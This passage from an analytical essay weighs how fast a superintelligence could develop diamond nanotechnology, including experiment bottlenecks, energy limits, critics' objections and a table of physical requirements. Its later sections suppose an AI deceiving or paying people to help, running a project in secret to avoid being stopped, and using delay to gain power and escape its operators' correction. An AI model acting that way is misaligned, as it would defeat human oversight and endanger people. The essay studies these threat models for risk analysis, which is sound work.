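| 50% | 10.1 years | 10 years |
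| 10% | 2.2 years | 2 years |
| 1% | 5 months | 2.4 months |
| 0.1% | 2.6 months | 8 days |

If people would spend a tenth of the project waiting, making the AI a hundred times faster again saves only about two months, while cutting the waiting from 10 percent to 1 percent saves nearly two years. However fast it thought, a superintelligence could therefore finish in days only if it eliminated almost all the waiting.

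Forecasters have rarely tried to estimate that waiting time. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Ho (2026) complain that people have thought hard about how good AIs will become but not about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. They quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Denain and Ho find it quite plausible that AIs could soon far surpass human experts, but they are less sure that such technologies are held back mainly by a shortage of brilliant workers.

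They propose that researchers define one technology precisely, state what the AIs can do and what equipment they have, then estimate how long the work would take. They could think of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. Nobody seems to have done the same for a nanofactory.

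People can't predict what a superintelligence would think of, so Denain and Ho suggest starting with a billion AIs that are only as good as top human experts. If these could build a nanofactory within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, a superintelligence still might, but the attempt would at least show which steps require more than human ability.

### How far thought can replace tests

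Yudkowsky and Soares accept that waiting for experimental results would become the main bottleneck for very fast minds. They reply that such minds would work on the bottleneck. If Anyone Builds It lists several ways to do so:

- Work out the answer from existing data.
- Find a quicker test that is just as reliable.
- Run many quick but unreliable tests at the same time.
- Combine several tests in one experiment and untangle the results afterwards.
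- Build equipment that runs experiments faster.
- Build something that works whichever of the best guesses is right.

In work on diamond, an AI could compensate for unreliable tests by running many at once. If a quick test gives the right answer only 70 percent of the time, the majority result of 25 tests would be right about 98 percent of the time. This works only if the tests go wrong for different reasons. If all 25 used the same contaminated surface, they could all give the same wrong answer.

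Building for every possibility gets harder as the number of uncertain facts grows. Ten uncertain facts, each with two possible answers, can combine in 1,024 ways. If the affected parts work independently, the designer can include two versions of each, or 20 parts in all. If the parts affect one another, as the tools, surface and feedstock of an assembler would, the designer may have to consider all 1,024 combinations.

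Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is Einstein. Astronomers first confirmed his theory of gravity with new observations in 1919, when they photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse. But careful physicists already had good reason to accept it, because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. If Anyone Builds It gives the wait for new observations as eight years, which is right only if the count starts in 1911. That year, Einstein's unfinished theory predicted half as much bending of starlight as his final version of 1915. He corrected the figure by theory alone, before anyone had measured it, so the example supports Yudkowsky and Soares's case more strongly than they suggest.

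Einstein's example is less helpful for nanotechnology. He was looking for one law that applies everywhere. Designers of diamond tools already have their law, the Schrödinger equation, and need to know what it implies for hundreds of particular tools and surfaces. They may be unable to calculate some of the answers accurately enough, and existing measurements may not contain those answers.

The Human Genome Project, another of their examples, supports both sides. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment, so their average pace then must have been more than five times that of the previous eleven years. The project still took 13 years, partly because people had to develop the better equipment first.

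Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Programmers experiment constantly because mistakes do little harm, whereas a probe's builders try hard to get it right before launch. This shows that people can manage with fewer trials when they have to. But a probe's builders, like the designer of a circuit board, use familiar parts, which the first diamond assembler would not have. They also test the finished craft before launch by shaking, heating and freezing it.

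The computational physicist's main objection is that an AI relying on human laboratory workers would have to go at their pace. It could avoid relying on them only with a highly automated laboratory, he argued, and building one would itself require people and probably take more than a few years. In a discussion at the newsletter Understanding AI, one writer makes a similar point about rockets. A million fast AIs could design one much sooner than people could, but somebody would still have to build and test it.

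One of the physicist's readers answered that the people would only be carrying out the AI's exact instructions, so they wouldn't need weeks to decide what to try next. With a whole country helping, the reader added, an automated laboratory might take less than a year or two to build. The reader is probably right about the time spent on decisions, but loading a sample, cooling a microscope and making a new tool molecule would still take hours, days or weeks.

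The physicist guessed that diamond nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the pace of 2023, if they were possible at all. He expected AI to speed up the work only somewhat over the following decade, but he left out the possibility of an AI that rapidly improves itself. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, but CBN has since done it hundreds of times on silicon. He also said AI mainly helped him with code and grant applications, whereas AI systems can now do research-level calculations in theoretical physics. His point about laboratories has held up better, because even Oak Ridge's automated microscope needed people to repair its tip.

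### What has to come from outside the mind

A superintelligence could produce better designs, choose better experiments and diagnose failures faster, but the other things the work requires would have to come from the physical world.

| Requirement | What better thinking could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | How many are necessary, and which | The results that no feasible calculation can provide |
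| Equipment | How simple and fast it is | Building the first of each kind |
| Materials | How much goes to waste | Pure ingredients and clean surfaces |
| Energy | Losses from friction and computing | The minimum that thermodynamics sets |
| Elapsed time | The number of rounds, and how many run at once | Steps that have to wait for earlier results |
| Labour | How much skill and judgment it takes | People or robots to do the physical work |

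Better design can reduce several of these requirements at once. If Anyone Builds It reports that a later design for a device like Drexler's four-million-atom arm, this time drawn atom by atom, needed only 2,596 atoms, about 1,500 times fewer. The smaller device would probably have less reach, and nobody has built either one. But a builder placing one atom a minute could in principle finish the smaller one in two days, and would need nearly eight years for the larger.

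Energy is different because physics sets a minimum requirement that no design could reduce. A replicator that gets its carbon from carbon dioxide in the air needs at least 33 megajoules per kilogram of carbon to separate it from the oxygen. Full sunlight delivers about a kilowatt per square metre, so even a perfectly efficient machine would need about nine hours to collect that much energy from one square metre. This would not prevent replicators from working, since plants grow with much lower efficiency, but it does limit how fast they could grow on sunlight.

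Labour is the requirement that depends most on circumstances. An AI could do most laboratory work without people if the world had many capable robots. If few were available, it would have to persuade, pay or deceive people into helping, and each extra helper might ask questions. Building more robots would help, but that also takes factories and time.

### Possible, eventually, or soon and in secret

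People who argue about the scenario often treat three claims as one, though the evidence for each is very different. The first is that such machines can exist. The second is that a superintelligence could eventually build them. The third, and most alarming, is that it could build them quickly, without anyone noticing in time to stop it.

Knowing that something can exist is little help in predicting when anyone will make it. In his 1959 talk, Feynman calculated that all the information in the world's books would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, at 100 atoms per bit. *If Anyone Builds It* rightly praises the calculation as remarkably far-sighted. But more than 60 years later, after enormous spending by the electronics industry, a two-terabyte memory card holds only about a fifty-seventh as much and takes up more space.

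If the machines can exist, it is hard to doubt that a superintelligence with unlimited time and resources could build them. One of the physicist's readers proposed imagining a galaxy of superintelligences working for a million years, and the physicist agreed that they would almost certainly succeed if success was possible at all. But he objected that a galaxy has vastly more computers, materials and laboratories than Earth, so the example is a poor guide to what could happen here in a few years. The reader, who takes the danger seriously, guessed that a million superintelligences on Earth would have about a 50 percent chance of building some very powerful kind of nanofactory within a few years, but only about a 5 percent chance of building one made of diamondoid.

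An AI would also have to trade speed against secrecy. It could finish sooner by running thousands of experiments at once, but the laboratories, equipment and staff would be hard to hide. Relying on a few unsuspecting helpers could keep the project hidden, though more of the experiments would then have to be done one after another. The physicist thought that people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project if they bothered to look. Whether he is right depends on how large the project has to be, which nobody knows. If a superintelligence needed only a few dozen well-chosen tests, ordinary commercial laboratories might do them without noticing anything unusual.

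An AI might not need to work in secret. Governments and companies would want a machine that made medicines, computers and strong materials cheaply, and they could openly give an AI money, laboratories and permission to build it. That would make the project faster and far easier to monitor, though the people monitoring it might not understand what the AI had designed.

Doubts about diamond nanotechnology don't settle whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares left the technology out of the takeover story in their book because they think an AI could win without it. Drexler, who has more reason than anyone to stress nanotechnology's importance, writes in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AI is pivotal and physical technologies are secondary. He expects more ordinary advances in robotics, production and automated research to have effects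 broadly similar to those of nanotechnology.

The length of the delay could still matter a great deal. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that an AI that can't yet replace human workers has reason to cooperate with them, which would give researchers time to study it, correct its aims or shut it down. The post therefore advises against asking an early superintelligence to build nanomachines, since that could end its dependence on people. This advice is sensible but works only if the AI's operators follow it, other developers do the same, and the AI does not use the delay to gain power in another way.
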